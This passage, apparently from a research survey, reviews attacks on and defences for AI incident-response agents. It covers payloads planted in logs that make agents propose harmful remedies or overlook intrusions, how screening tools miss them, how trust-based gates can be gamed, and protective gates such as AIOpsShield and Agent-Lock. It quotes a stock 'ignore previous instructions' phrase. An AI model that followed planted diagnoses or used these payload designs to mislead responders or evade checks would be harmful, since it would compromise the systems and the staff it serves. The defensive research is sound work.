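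The agencies want the need for approval to depend on an action's impact, its likelihood and how easily staff can reverse it, which broadly matches the decision model. They say system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. They also warn that if a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision. Saltzer and Schroeder saw much the same danger in remembered results. For moderate risks, the agencies suggest approval by several agents, but this would not add much protection unless those agents used independent sources.

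The six agencies also advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. On a strict reading, this would rule out an agent that isolates production servers. Other recent advice is more favourable to automated defence. In separate guidance for cyber defenders, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) says AI can significantly strengthen security, but warns that "reliance on untrusted inputs" and automated actions without adequate safeguards can create new attack paths. In a July notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) encourages organisations to begin with lower-risk uses and to increase an agent's autonomy only as confidence and assurance measures mature. It also recommends approval points for higher-risk actions and a way to halt the agent. Halting an agent that was about to isolate FS-7 leaves the server connected, so the person who receives the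 escalation has to decide quickly whether to disconnect it.

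## Experiments with attackers who write what the responder reads

Refusing to act after a failed check does not prevent telemetry injection, because the records are genuine and no check fails. The attack's success depends on whether the agent treats the attacker's text as true. Pasquini and colleagues used AIOpsDoom, a tool that carries out the whole attack without inside knowledge of the target, to measure how often agents do this.

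### A false diagnosis planted from outside

AIOpsDoom first explores the application's public pages and lists the places that accept input. It then sends faulty requests containing the attacker's text, because applications tend to log an error together with the input that caused it. The tool sends many requests because it has no way to determine in advance which ones will leave a record. In one run against a social network application, 120 requests produced 29 records containing the text. The burst of errors usually also raises the alert that starts the agent.

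The planted text, or payload, has two parts. The "lead" gives a plausible cause for the errors the agent is investigating. The attacker produces those errors, so they can write a lead that matches. The "body" recommends a remedy that fits the supposed cause but harms the system. Pasquini and colleagues call the technique adversarial reward-hacking because the payload offers the agent a quick way to complete its task. The name refers to the tendency of AI systems to take shortcuts that earn a reward without doing the intended work.

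In one documented run, the agent first read network and memory metrics. At its fifth step, it fetched the web server's logs, which contained the payload. It then repeated the attacker's diagnosis and recommended the attacker's remedy, which was to install software from a source the attacker controlled. The agent also looked up the web server's exact version, which the payload had not mentioned, and added it to the diagnosis. An engineer reviewing the proposal would have seen an accurate detail about the system used to support a false diagnosis.

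The main experiment used AIOpsLab, a benchmark that simulates cloud services and the tools for running them. It covered three applications (a social network, an online shop and a hotel booking service), two agent designs (ReAct and Flash) and two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1). The attacker tried to get the agent to propose one of three remedies: adding a malicious software source, downgrading a program to a vulnerable version, or weakening a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for a total of 180 trials. In each trial, the agent had up to 35 steps to propose a remedy.

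A trial counted as a success for the attacker if another language model, o4-mini, judged that the agent's remedy matched the one the attacker intended. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes. A sample of 20 cannot exclude an error rate of up to about 14%, but the true rate is probably much lower because the comparison is simple.

### How often the agents adopted it

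The agents proposed the attacker's remedy in 90% of the trials.

| What varied | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, online shop 92%, hotel booking 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Remedy | Vulnerable downgrade 93%, malicious source 88%, weaker setting 88% |

Results varied by application because each recorded the attacker's text differently. In the hotel service, an outsider could write only into traces, which recorded the addresses of requested pages. Web addresses replace spaces and some punctuation with codes, and the agents often ignored the garbled text. The shop recorded a lot of telemetry that outsiders could not influence, so an agent sometimes finished without reading a planted record. A few readable records still seem to be enough, since the attack succeeded in 92% of the trials in the shop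 even though the attacker averaged only about one planted record for every 18 requests.

GPT-4.1 resisted the attack more often than GPT-4o. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that more advanced models are more likely to notice that repair advice does not belong in a log entry. Even so, GPT-4.1 combined with Flash, which includes steps for reviewing its own work, adopted the false remedy in 82% of its trials. The same combination also proposed the attacker's remedy in 11 of 15 trials when it inspected the applications on a schedule, with no alert or other sign that anything was wrong.

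To test whether the wording mattered, the researchers replaced the false diagnosis with ten standard prompt-injection phrasings, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, each followed by a harmful remedy. They chose the combination that was easiest to attack (the social network, ReAct and GPT-4o), switched off the model's external safeguards and tried each phrasing three times. No attempt succeeded. The agent identified the text as malicious and proposed countermeasures in about half of the attempts, and ignored the text in most of the others.

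Direct orders can still work in logs, as they did in most of He and Yu's trials with plain logs. The two studies used different models, texts and tasks, and it is unclear which difference explains the gap in results. But a team that tested its agent with only the ten standard phrasings would have concluded that it was safe, even though false diagnoses succeeded 97% of the time on the same application.

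Programs that screen text for prompt injection also missed most of the payloads. Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 flagged none of them, and DataSentinel, a research tool, flagged 15%. None of the three raised a false alarm on clean text. Koetzle and Pasquini, in *Worried About Attackers Compromising AIOps Agents?*, argue that the payloads are too different from the attacks the detectors learned to recognise, not that the detectors are broken. This is plausible, since a false diagnosis reads like ordinary technical writing.

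The 90% figure measures proposed remedies, so it does not account for the chance that an engineer or a gate would stop them. The applications also had no real fault, so there was no true diagnosis to find. An agent investigating a real failure might find the actual cause before reaching the false diagnosis. However, an attacker who can trigger the alert can choose a moment when nothing else is wrong.

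### Removing the text that outsiders wrote

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which removes outsiders' text before the agent reads it. It does not try to judge whether a text is malicious. It relies on finding out beforehand which fields outsiders can fill, much as an origin label would record, and it works as follows:

1. Before the agent goes into service, the defender runs AIOpsDoom's request generator against their own application, with a unique marker in place of a payload.
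2. AIOpsShield searches the resulting logs, metrics and traces for the marker. Outsiders can fill any field that contains it.
3. For each kind of record, the software derives a template that separates the fields from the fixed text and marks the fields outsiders can fill as untrusted. A language model writes the templates for loosely structured logs.
4. While the agent is working, AIOpsShield matches incoming records against the templates and replaces each untrusted value with a neutral name, such as "User#12".

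The same value always gets the same name, so the agent can still tell that one user caused forty errors. The stored records do not change, and engineers can read the original text.

The setup produced 84 templates for the social network, 132 for the shop and 12 for the hotel service. The researchers then repeated their attacks, and none succeeded.

This protection depends on whether the setup found every field that outsiders can fill. A payload in a missed field reaches the agent. A software update could add a new field, so the defender would need to repeat the setup after updates. The repeated attacks were a weak test of coverage, because the same program generated both the attacks and the requests used in the setup. An attacker with a different tool or more patience might find a field that the setup missed.

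Pasquini and colleagues argue that the defender has the advantage in this search because the defender can read the source code and add entry points by hand. The researchers acknowledge that some records may have too little structure for a template and that the generated templates may contain errors, so they recommend checking the templates manually. AIOpsShield does not protect against someone who tampers with the agent's tools or with inputs other than telemetry. It also does not remove the false alarm. If an attacker requests a hundred missing pages, the telemetry still contains a hundred errors after AIOpsShield has replaced the addresses, and the agent will investigate a fault that does not exist.

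Removing text might also remove evidence that the agent needs. To measure this, the researchers had a Flash agent with GPT-4.1 attempt twelve tasks three times each, with real faults and no attack. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and in 17 of 36 with it. A difference of one run could easily be chance, but the test was not very sensitive. On five tasks the agent failed every time without AIOpsShield, and also every time with it, so AIOpsShield could not have made its results worse. The tasks also covered only two kinds of fault, a wrongly configured network port and an unregistered database user, and text typed by customers probably wouldn't help much with either.

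In security work, the attacker's text is often the main evidence. A web request sent to break into a system may look suspicious only because of what the attacker typed into it. On FS-7, ransomware might give every encrypted file the same unusual ending, and replacing the file names with neutral ones would hide that pattern. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to carry over to security operations centres. Their defence may work less well there, because it depends on the agent being able to do without outsiders' text.

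### Text that hides an attack

An attacker may prefer that the responder in a security operations centre does nothing. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested attacks in which a single request carries both the break-in attempt and text meant to make a language model overlook it.

The researchers generated artificial logs of common attacks, such as password guessing and SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an input field. They added a misleading text to one field of each malicious log. The model, gpt-4o-mini, then labelled the log, summarised it or recommended a response. The study tested every combination of these three tasks, four kinds of text and four levels of defence, for a total of 48 conditions, each with 120 malicious and 80 harmless logs. A text succeeded if the model labelled the attack benign, recommended no action, or wrote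 a summary that omitted the attack or presented the attacker's account as true.

Without any defence, the success rates were:

| Added text | Labels | Summaries | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direct order to ignore instructions | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| A false claim of authority, such as a note attributed to a security manager | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Forged structure, such as a fake end of the log followed by a verdict | 17% | 96% | 39% |
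| An order disguised as encoded data | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row is a rough control. The model still detected the attacks when a field contained extra, irrelevant-looking text, so the failures in the other rows seem to come from the text's content. As in Pasquini and colleagues' experiment, direct orders did badly and texts that resembled legitimate material did well.

Forged structure corrupted 96% of the undefended summaries, but it rarely produced an explicit statement that the log was benign. More often, the summary left out the attack, played it down or presented the events as needing no action. Pandey and Bhujang point out that a monitor that checks only for benign labels would miss nearly all of these cases. An engineer who reads the summary instead of the log would probably miss them too.

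The simplest defence put each field between tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. A stronger version also filtered out suspicious keywords. The third defence kept the tags but not the filter, and limited the model's output to fixed choices, such as three permitted labels.

| Defence | Average success, all texts and tasks | Best text against labels | Best text against summaries | Best text against recommendations |
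|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Tags and a warning | 17.3% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Tags and a keyword filter | 13.2% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Tags and fixed outputs | 11.8% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

The averages overstate how well the defences work, because half of the texts rarely worked even without a defence. For false authority and forged structure alone, the average falls from about 50% with no defence to about 24% with fixed outputs. Even under the defence with the lowest average, an attacker who knew which text worked best could have hidden a third of the attacks from the classifier.

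Fixed outputs also had an unexpected drawback: false claims of authority fooled the classifier in 33% of cases, compared with 15% with tags alone. Each rate has a margin of error of roughly 7 to 9 percentage points, so the difference is probably real. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the claim still reached the model and had more influence when the model had to choose from a short list. Limiting the output ensures that the model gives a permitted answer, but that answer may still be wrong.

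These attacks can get around a deny-by-default rule that covers only actions. A gate would normally check a proposal to isolate FS-7, but it might not check a decision to close the alert, even though closing it would leave the ransomware running. Pandey and Bhujang recommend requiring the model to cite specific fields to support any benign verdict. It should be allowed to recommend inaction only when the evidence is explicit and a program can check it. For example, a responder could close an alert about renamed files on FS-7 only if the company's change records list a migration at that time and the attacker cannot write to those records.

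The study also reports success rates only for the malicious logs, so it does not measure how many false alarms each defence would cause. The model had no tools for looking up further evidence. An agent that could compare the log with FS-7's disk activity might discover the deception, but it might also read more planted text.

### Intruders who alter the telemetry

An intruder who already controls part of the network can change the telemetry directly, without needing persuasive text. Earlier experiments with such intruders involved defenders trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. According to Pasquini and colleagues, Molina-Markham and colleagues showed in 2021 that an intruder could influence such a defender by tampering with its telemetry, for example from a remote-access program on the target. In 2025, Burbano and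 colleagues studied a similar attack by an intruder who had partly compromised the system and could create or modify logs and alerts at will to influence the defender's actions.

AIOpsShield would not stop these intruders. It replaces only values in fields that outsiders can fill, so a false count from a compromised sensor would reach the responder unchanged.

Zhang and colleagues designed C-MADF, their system of two opposing policies, with this kind of intruder in mind. They define an attack called Shadow-Jitter, in which the intruder distorts telemetry. They cap the size of each distortion, the share of channels the intruder controls, the delay of any reading, and the share of false data in the history the system learns from. They also assume that at least one trustworthy source remains visible and that the intruder cannot tamper with C-MADF itself.

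Under this model, they prove a bound on how much tampering can change the rate of wrongful actions. Let *P* be the distribution of harmless telemetry before tampering and *Q* the distribution afterwards. The total variation distance *d* between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Since a disruptive action by a fixed decision rule is one such event,

|Pr*_Q_*[disruptive action] − Pr*_P_*[disruptive action]| ≤ *d*

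Suppose a responder wrongly isolates a server in 1.8% of harmless cases, and an intruder can alter a random 5% of cases. Then *d* is at most 0.05, and the rate of wrongful isolation is at most 6.8%. But if the intruder can alter every reading, *d* may be close to 1 even if each change is small, and the bound then allows almost any rate.

Another result is that adding an approval step to a decision rule cannot increase the rate of wrongful actions, because the step can only block actions that the rule would otherwise take. The step does not limit the rate of wrongful inaction. An intruder who wants to delay a response could try to make C-MADF's two policies disagree, so that the system hands the case to a person.

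The published results tables cover only the detection of attacks in the public device-traffic dataset and include no tests with altered telemetry. On this dataset, removing the learned model of cause and effect raised the false-positive rate from 1.8% to 59.4%, and removing the more cautious policy raised it to 21.2%. Whether these components also help when an intruder is distorting the data is still unknown, and Zhang and colleagues call for more tests of sustained poisoning.

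### Investigations with missing records

An intruder may also delete records, and logs are often incomplete for ordinary reasons. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language-model agents investigate intrusions when records are missing. Its 56 simulated intrusions are based on published reports about advanced persistent threats, skilled attackers who aim to stay in a network unnoticed. Fewer than one in a thousand of the benchmark's 16.4 million log records belong to an attack.

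An agent receives three leads, only one of which comes from the intrusion. It searches the logs and writes a report that cites specific records, but it cannot change anything in the network. The instructions warn that an empty search result does not prove an alert false, because the relevant record may be missing.

The main experiments used ten of the intrusions under up to seven conditions. The share of attack steps that the remaining logs could prove varied widely:

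| Available logs | Provable attack steps |
|---|---|
| Everything | 97.3% |
| Everything except records that prove one chosen step | 85.3% |
| Logs from servers and workstations only | 85.3% |
| Recent records only, going back four to eight hours depending on the source | 65.3% |
| Network logs only | 37.3% |

In this benchmark, a short storage period removed more evidence than an intruder's deletion aimed at one step of the attack. The deletion might still matter more in practice if it removes evidence of the step that would have triggered a response.

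The agents also missed much of the available evidence. Across eleven models, they found sufficient evidence for 44.3% of the provable steps on average and cited it for only 25.0%. GPT-6-Astra did best, finding sufficient evidence for 75.5% and citing it for 48.2%. With complete logs, it found evidence for 80.3% of the provable steps, while the searches prescribed for the three leads covered only 16.4%, so its own searches found evidence that the prescribed ones did not.

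Changing the logs affected which steps the reports documented more than how many. Wang and colleagues compared reports based on complete logs with reports based only on logs from servers and workstations, and counted only steps that both sets of logs could prove. The share of documented steps fell slightly, from 27.5% to 25.9%. But 35.5% of the steps documented with complete logs were missing from the other reports, and newly documented steps made up for most of the loss. The agent had not found sufficient evidence for about 73% of the missing steps, and had found the evidence but failed to cite it for the rest.

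In one case, both the complete and the reduced logs contained the records proving how an intruder's file appeared on a server. The agent found these records in the complete logs by searching for the server. With the reduced logs, it tried to search a web log that was no longer there and never found them.

Some of this instability probably has little to do with the missing sources. The comparisons use separate runs, and an agent may search differently each time even with the same logs. In another condition, the researchers removed only harmless records, and 26% of the documented steps still disappeared from the reports. When they removed the evidence for one chosen step, 21% of the other documented steps disappeared. The conditions covered somewhat different cases, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but they are no evidence that the targeted deletion disrupted the rest of the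 investigation more than the harmless one did.

Therefore, if an agent's report leaves out a step, that is weak evidence that the step didn't happen. If the agent reports that ransomware reached FS-7 and doesn't mention a second server, a responder that isolates only FS-7 may leave an infected machine connected. A second investigation that starts from different leads might find that machine, as long as the records still exist.

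### What remains unknown about newer models

Pasquini and colleagues planted misleading text in the logs, as did Pandey and Bhujang, but the two groups tested only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and gpt-4o-mini, which date from 2024 and 2025. Their success rates do not show how often a model such as GPT-6-Astra would adopt a planted diagnosis or overlook a disguised attack. Wang and colleagues tested models from 2026 but did not plant misleading text. APTInvestBench does not measure this either, because a model that is good at finding evidence could still accept false evidence.

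Estimates based on older models can be badly wrong, and only testing the real model shows which ones are. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst, a simple program with success rates based on earlier research, and compared it with gpt-4o-mini. The program predicted that direct orders would hide 92% of attacks from an undefended classifier, but with gpt-4o-mini they hid none. It predicted 95% for forged structure in undefended summaries, and the real figure was 96%.

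Newer models may do better. GPT-4.1 resisted false diagnoses more often than GPT-4o, and a more capable agent may be more likely to check a claimed fault against the system itself. But two models are too few to establish a trend. The attackers in both studies also did not adapt their texts to the agent's responses, whereas a real attacker could get access to the same model and revise a payload until it worked. A 2026 model that resisted the payloads from these experiments might therefore still fail against payloads written specifically for it.

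A low success rate might not be enough protection either, because an attacker can keep trying. But retrying may help the attacker less than it would if the model's errors were random, since a model that rejects a text once may keep rejecting it, and repeated attempts could alert the staff.

The other half of the attack depends much less on the model, because the application determines whether an outsider can put readable text into a log. A team can find many of the fields outsiders can write to by running the setup phase of AIOpsShield on its own system. It can then plant false diagnoses in those fields and see what its agent proposes. It would need to repeat this second test whenever it changes the model.

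## Tests of gates that withhold automated actions

Even if a model reaches a false diagnosis, a gate can stop the model's proposed remedy. Researchers have built several gates for security operations centres and tested them mostly on invented incidents. A related experiment on road signals measured how evidence ages while a gate is deciding, which those tests leave out.

### How Agent-Lock reaches a verdict

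Addington (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, presents Agent-Lock, a deny-by-default gate between a language-model agent and the tools that act on a company's network. Its main purpose is to stop the agent from disabling machines that everything else depends on, such as a domain controller, the server that checks logins on a Windows network. It works in four steps:

1. Agent-Lock cleans each log record before the agent reads it. It removes or escapes text that looks like an instruction and tags each field with its source.
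2. The agent submits a typed request instead of free text. The request names the action, the target, the evidence and its source, and a way to undo the action.
3. Fixed rules compare the request with the company's records of its machines, accounts, maintenance windows and approved changes. A high-impact action also needs evidence from a source whose trust score is above a threshold.
4. Further rules look at sequences of actions. They cap the number of disruptive actions in a given period and refuse any sequence that would cut off monitoring or login services. If the agent attempts more than three medium-risk actions within a minute, the case goes to a person.

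Agent-Lock's verdict on an action is allow, block or escalate. The company's asset register lists its machines in four tiers, with tier 0 the most critical. Agent-Lock blocks every disruptive action on a tier-0 machine and treats any machine missing from the register as tier 0.

This default protects a new domain controller that nobody has registered yet. It would also protect an intruder's laptop plugged into the office network, because the laptop is not registered either. In the published design, only an escalation pages a person. A block returns an error to the agent and adds an entry to a decision log, so staff may not notice that the laptop is still connected.

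### A theorem that ignores the logs

Addington proves that if an attacker has forged at most one log record used in a decision, Agent-Lock carries out no action that disrupts a tier-0 machine. The proof assumes that the register labels tier-0 machines correctly, that the tools do only what the gate allowed, and that the attacker cannot change the register or Agent-Lock's code.

A forged record may change what the agent proposes, but it cannot turn a block into an approval, because the rule blocks any disruptive action on a tier-0 machine regardless of the agent's reasons.

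The proof does not depend on the limit of one record. The rule does not use the logs, so the proof would hold even if the attacker had forged all of them. In this respect the theorem is stronger than Addington states. It does require an untampered register with correct labels, much as Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati's lemma requires a clean view of the request.

An attacker who can edit the register could relabel a domain controller as tier 3 and then forge an alert that implicates it. Agent-Lock's other checks might still block the isolation, but the theorem would no longer apply. The attacker could also take a machine they already control and relabel it as tier 0 or delete its entry. Agent-Lock would then block isolation of that machine without violating its guarantee.

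Labels can also be wrong without an attacker. Agent-Lock copies the register once an hour and caches tiers for up to 60 minutes, so a correction could take almost two hours to reach the gate. If FS-7 failed and staff moved its standby up to tier 0, the gate might keep applying the standby's old tier during the incident.

Addington's examples of disruptive actions are isolating a machine, shutting it down, revoking a user and changing access rules. The sample code for the tier-0 rule covers only the first two. Blocking a domain controller's network address or stopping its login process could be just as disruptive, so a company would have to complete the list of disruptive actions before relying on the theorem.

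### Fifty synthetic incidents

Addington tested Agent-Lock on 50 cases, made by wrapping network traffic in artificial log entries. The traffic came from Bot-IoT, a public dataset of attacks on connected devices. An agent handled each case five times. Addington compared Agent-Lock with a baseline of GPT-4 without a gate, and with a system that checked only the format of the agent's requests.

| Outcome | No gate | Format check only | Agent-Lock |
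|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action on 20 real threats | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Violations on 15 unusual but harmless events | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Violations on 10 prompt injections and 5 spoofed logs | 22% | 18% | 0% |

A violation is a destructive or incorrect action that the agent carried out. Agent-Lock eliminated violations while refusing only 6% of the valid actions. The format check helped little because a request for the wrong action can still be well formed.

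The five spoofed logs falsely implicated internal machines, so they are the closest test of a forged alert about FS-7. Addington reports their results only in combination with those of the ten injections. If the implicated machines were all tier 0, the tier-0 rule alone would have blocked every request, and a designer could learn little from the result about forged alerts against ordinary servers. Five cases would also be too few to estimate a failure rate, even with five runs of each.

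Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Fifteen cases with five runs each make 75 runs, but 14% and 22% of 75 are 10.5 and 16.5, which are not whole numbers of runs. In a separate test, Addington switched off the check on the evidence's source, and 8 of the 10 injections succeeded, compared with none when it was on. But 8 successes would be more than half of the 15 cases in the last row, where the agent with no gate had a violation rate of only 22%. The two tests may have counted success differently. The direction of the results is plausible, but the effect sizes are uncertain.

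The experiments measured only the checks on individual requests, which added an average of 54 milliseconds to GPT-4's response time of two to five seconds. The rules on sequences of actions remain untested, and Addington lists out-of-date registers among the next things to test.

The sample code for the source check also has a gap, because it looks up the trust score of whichever source the agent names in its request. If planted text in a web header leads the agent to cite the sensor on FS-7, the gate will look up the sensor's score instead of the header's. The refund rule described earlier has the same weakness, because the model supplies the order date. Agent-Lock's requests include a reference to the supporting record, so the gate could fetch that record and check the source itself.

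### Earning and losing trust

Agent-Lock adjusts each source's trust score after an incident, depending on whether its evidence proved correct and the resulting action was safe. If *τ* is the current score and *η* is the learning rate, the new score is

*τ′* = (1 − *η*)*τ* + *ηy*

where *y* is 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one. Suppose a source starts at 0.6, the rate is 0.1 and the threshold for high-impact actions is 0.8. After *n* good outcomes in a row, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.9*ⁿ*. Six good outcomes raise it to 0.787 and a seventh to 0.809, which qualifies the source.

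An attacker who controls a source could therefore report truthfully seven times and then lie. If staff discover the lie, the score drops to 0.728, and three more good outcomes restore it. Addington proves that these updates never endanger tier-0 machines, because the tier-0 rule ignores trust scores. For other machines, good outcomes can widen what the agent may do, and the proof shows only that bad outcomes cannot.

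Experiments with groups of cooperating agents suggest that an agent can gain trust and then abuse it. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) found that an agent could earn trust by answering correctly during a warm-up period and then use it to mislead the others. Continuing to update trust after the warm-up restored much of the group's resistance. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) examines reputation that carries over between skills, and found that a single fabricated success at one skill was enough for an agent to win work that required another. Agent-Lock keeps a separate score for each source and field, but not for each kind of claim, so a source could earn trust with routine reports about minor machines and then use it for a false report about FS-7.

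A designer could make trust slower to gain and faster to lose. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) does this for agents rather than sources. A good outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, and an anomaly removes 30% of the score. At these rates, going from 0.6 to 0.8 would take 69 good outcomes instead of seven, and recovering from an anomaly at 0.8 would take 79 more.

Harsher penalties also make it easier for an attacker to discredit an honest sensor. The customer who renames harmless files on FS-7 causes a false alarm, which may count as a bad outcome for the sensor. Under Agent-Lock's rule with the same numbers, two false alarms would lower the sensor's score from 0.95 to 0.77, below the threshold. With a 30% penalty, one would be enough. The gate might then withhold the isolation when real ransomware arrives.

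### Limiting the responder to a short list

Other designs restrict what the agent can request. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) let the model choose from six kinds of action, such as blocking an address, stopping a process or disabling a user. The model supplies the action and its target but never writes a command. A manager program checks the target's format, inserts the target into a prepared command and scans the result for dangerous characters.

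A separate proxy screens the text that enters and leaves the model. The researchers tested it with 200 hostile inputs and 1,000 harmless log lines. They took the hostile inputs from public collections of harmful requests, placed them inside realistic log entries and disguised some of them. The model alone recognised 25.0% of the hostile inputs. The proxy raised this to 94.5%, with one false alarm. The median time per input rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, because a harmless input needed three model calls in a row. Putting a small model in front cut the median to 0.18 seconds, but detection fell to 58.0%. The test did not include plausible false diagnoses like those of Pasquini and colleagues, which other screening programs mostly missed.

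The researchers also ran three simulated attacks against the full system, with every action awaiting manual approval. From 54 alerts, the model proposed 41 actions:

- In a password-guessing attack, it correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times.
- In an attack that opened a remote command session, it proposed stopping a process but named the wrong target. The format check would have rejected the request.
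- In an attack using a stolen account, it proposed blocking the attacker's address four times and never proposed disabling the account.

Koutidis and colleagues count the last result as contained because blocking an address is a permitted action. But an intruder with a stolen password could log in again from another address. A short list of permitted actions limits the harm a wrong choice can do without ensuring that the chosen action works.

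This design remains vulnerable to false but well-formed inputs. If an attacker forges failed logins that appear to come from the company's mail server, the model may propose blocking that server's address. Koutidis and colleagues credit their validator with blocking actions induced by an attacker, but the checks they describe would not catch this one, because the action is on the list and the address has the right format. They acknowledge that an attacker can still influence the choice of action and target.

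*NOMOS* (2026) reports a similar gap in a gate for banking agents. The gate blocked all 183 calls that carried an attacker's account or credential, but it does not stop an injection that diverts a payment to someone the customer has paid before, because that payee appears in the account's history.

### When a refusal lets the attack continue

*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) measured what happened when a gate rejected a badly formed request during an attack. In this system, a file called a manifest lists the actions each agent may request and the fields its report must contain. The gate accepts only the agent's final report, and only if it has the right format and requests a listed action.

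The researchers ran 18 trials of a simulated ransomware attack on a small company network. One agent looked for communication with the attacker's server, and another looked for stolen data leaving the network. The researchers ran each agent with three models.

| Outcome | Trials | Infected machines per trial | Stolen files per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate accepted a network block | 13 | 1 | 0 |
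| Gate rejected a malformed report | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Agent reported that it had not confirmed an attack | 1 | 7 | 4 |

The accepted blocks all targeted the attacker's server and took effect 26 to 76 seconds after the agent received its first prompt. Refusing malformed reports prevented unpredictable actions, but in four trials it also let the attack run to completion. In one of these trials, the agent had produced eight reports while working but left the report out of its final answer. Barbieri and colleagues defend the strict rule because the agent's conclusion might have changed since an earlier report. The gate could instead page a person or prompt the agent to resubmit its report. Results also varied widely by model. GPT-5.2 contained the attack in all six of its trials, and GPT-4o mini did so in two of six.

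*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes gates that check an agent's tool calls against fixed rules. If a gate's own code fails, the gate lets the call through, for much the same reason that Cedar skips a faulty rule. An attacker who found an input that crashed a check could use it to bypass that check.

Every PocketAgents trial included an attack, so the 13 correct blocks do not show how often the system would block legitimate traffic. The researchers also excluded prompt injection and compromised logs from their tests. They argue that the manifest limits what a misled agent can do, but an action listed in it can still do harm. In one trial, the attacker's server and the company's monitoring service shared a network address and differed only in port number. A false record that led the agent to the wrong port could have cut off monitoring. Barbieri and colleagues currently check only after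 each run that the target appears in the telemetry, and they plan to have the gate make this check. That would catch a target the model had invented, but not one an attacker had written into the logs.

### Real incidents and persistent attackers

In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) asked two models to draft response plans for 200 real incidents from a security operations centre in the financial sector. A rule-based verifier then removed actions that needed approval but did not have it.

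Putting the rules in the prompt did not reliably make the models follow them. The share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's plans that broke a rule rose from 36% to 87%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 54% to 47%. Across all 800 plans, the verifier removed 466 actions, of which 431 would have restored a machine to service and 35 would have isolated one. None of the removals reduced the plans' overlap with what the analysts had done. This seems to be partly because the researchers inferred approval from the analysts' recorded tasks instead of from approval logs. The verifier also checks only whether a plan follows the rules, so it would accept an approved isolation based on a forged alert.

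In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) used a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure to test attackers who revise their text. A gate let a model close alerts it considered harmless only if the model's confidence was high and the risk score was below a limit. The attacker wrote plausible cover stories into fields they controlled, saw only the verdict and tried again.

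| Model | Attacks it had not already closed | Closed after cover stories, no gate | Closed after cover stories, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, up to eight attempts | 27 | 56% | 30% |
| Gemini 4, up to four attempts | 24 | 17% | 8% |

The attacker succeeded less often against the newer model, and the gate roughly halved the attacker's success with both models. But the gate relied partly on the confidence of the same model the attacker was trying to mislead. Canale's complete system added a rule that sends high-risk alerts to analysts before the model evaluates them. Of the 127 attacks the system detected in three simulated periods, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict, and the model missed none of the other 25. In three new periods, the model missed 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on its verdict.

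Canale also compared automatic containment with human review of every alert. The automatic version took a median of 8.9 minutes, compared with 28.7 under human review, but it contained only 17 attacks rather than 32. Two of its 16 actions per day affected harmless activity that resembled an attack.

### Evidence that expires on the road

Time is much tighter when an ambulance asks a traffic signal to turn green. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation with a simulated vehicle and intersection and real security hardware. A small computer standing in for the vehicle's on-board unit sends its hardware address and a fingerprint of its software to a roadside computer, which checks them against a list. The roadside computer also checks the latest evidence about its own software, since an intruder who had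 altered that software could grant any request.

The roadside computer renews the evidence about itself every two seconds, and the system tolerates gaps of up to ten seconds. When an ordinary gate reads the computer's status as "trusted", this therefore means only that the computer passed its check at some point in the last few seconds. At 110 kilometres per hour, a vehicle covers 61 metres in two seconds and 306 metres in ten.

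Nikou and colleagues replace the yes-or-no answer with four outcomes:

| Outcome | Condition | Basis in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Permit | Evidence is valid and fresh, and the decision is in time | Run on the hardware |
| Deny, integrity | The vehicle's unit is not on the list, or someone has altered the roadside software | Both cases run on the hardware |
| Deny, stale | The evidence is valid but too old | Calculated from the renewal interval |
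| Deny, late | The evidence is good but the decision comes too late | Never observed |

The time available is the distance to the signal divided by the vehicle's speed. A vehicle that sends its request from 20 metres away at 110 kilometres per hour leaves 0.65 seconds. This overstates the time available for the decision, since a real signal also needs time to change safely. In 50 trials, the decision took 0.42 seconds on average and 0.62 at most, so even the slowest would have arrived just within the 0.65-second limit.

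Old evidence was the larger problem. The researchers required the evidence to be no older than the time available to the vehicle. If *v* is the speed, *L* the decision time that 95% of trials stayed within (0.56 seconds) and *A* the age of the evidence when the request arrives, the vehicle must send its request from at least

*d* = *v*(*L* + *A*)

At 110 kilometres per hour, this distance is 17 metres with new evidence, 78 metres with evidence two seconds old and 323 metres with evidence ten seconds old. Of 60 combinations of distance, speed and evidence age, 46 met the requirements with a two-second renewal interval and 24 with a ten-second one. An ordinary gate would have granted the request in all 60.

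The age limit also causes the gate to report late decisions as stale evidence. The roadside computer collects its evidence before the request arrives, so the evidence is always at least as old as the time the decision took. Any decision that takes longer than the time the vehicle has therefore also uses evidence that is too old. Engineers who saw these reports might shorten the renewal interval when the real cause was a slow network.

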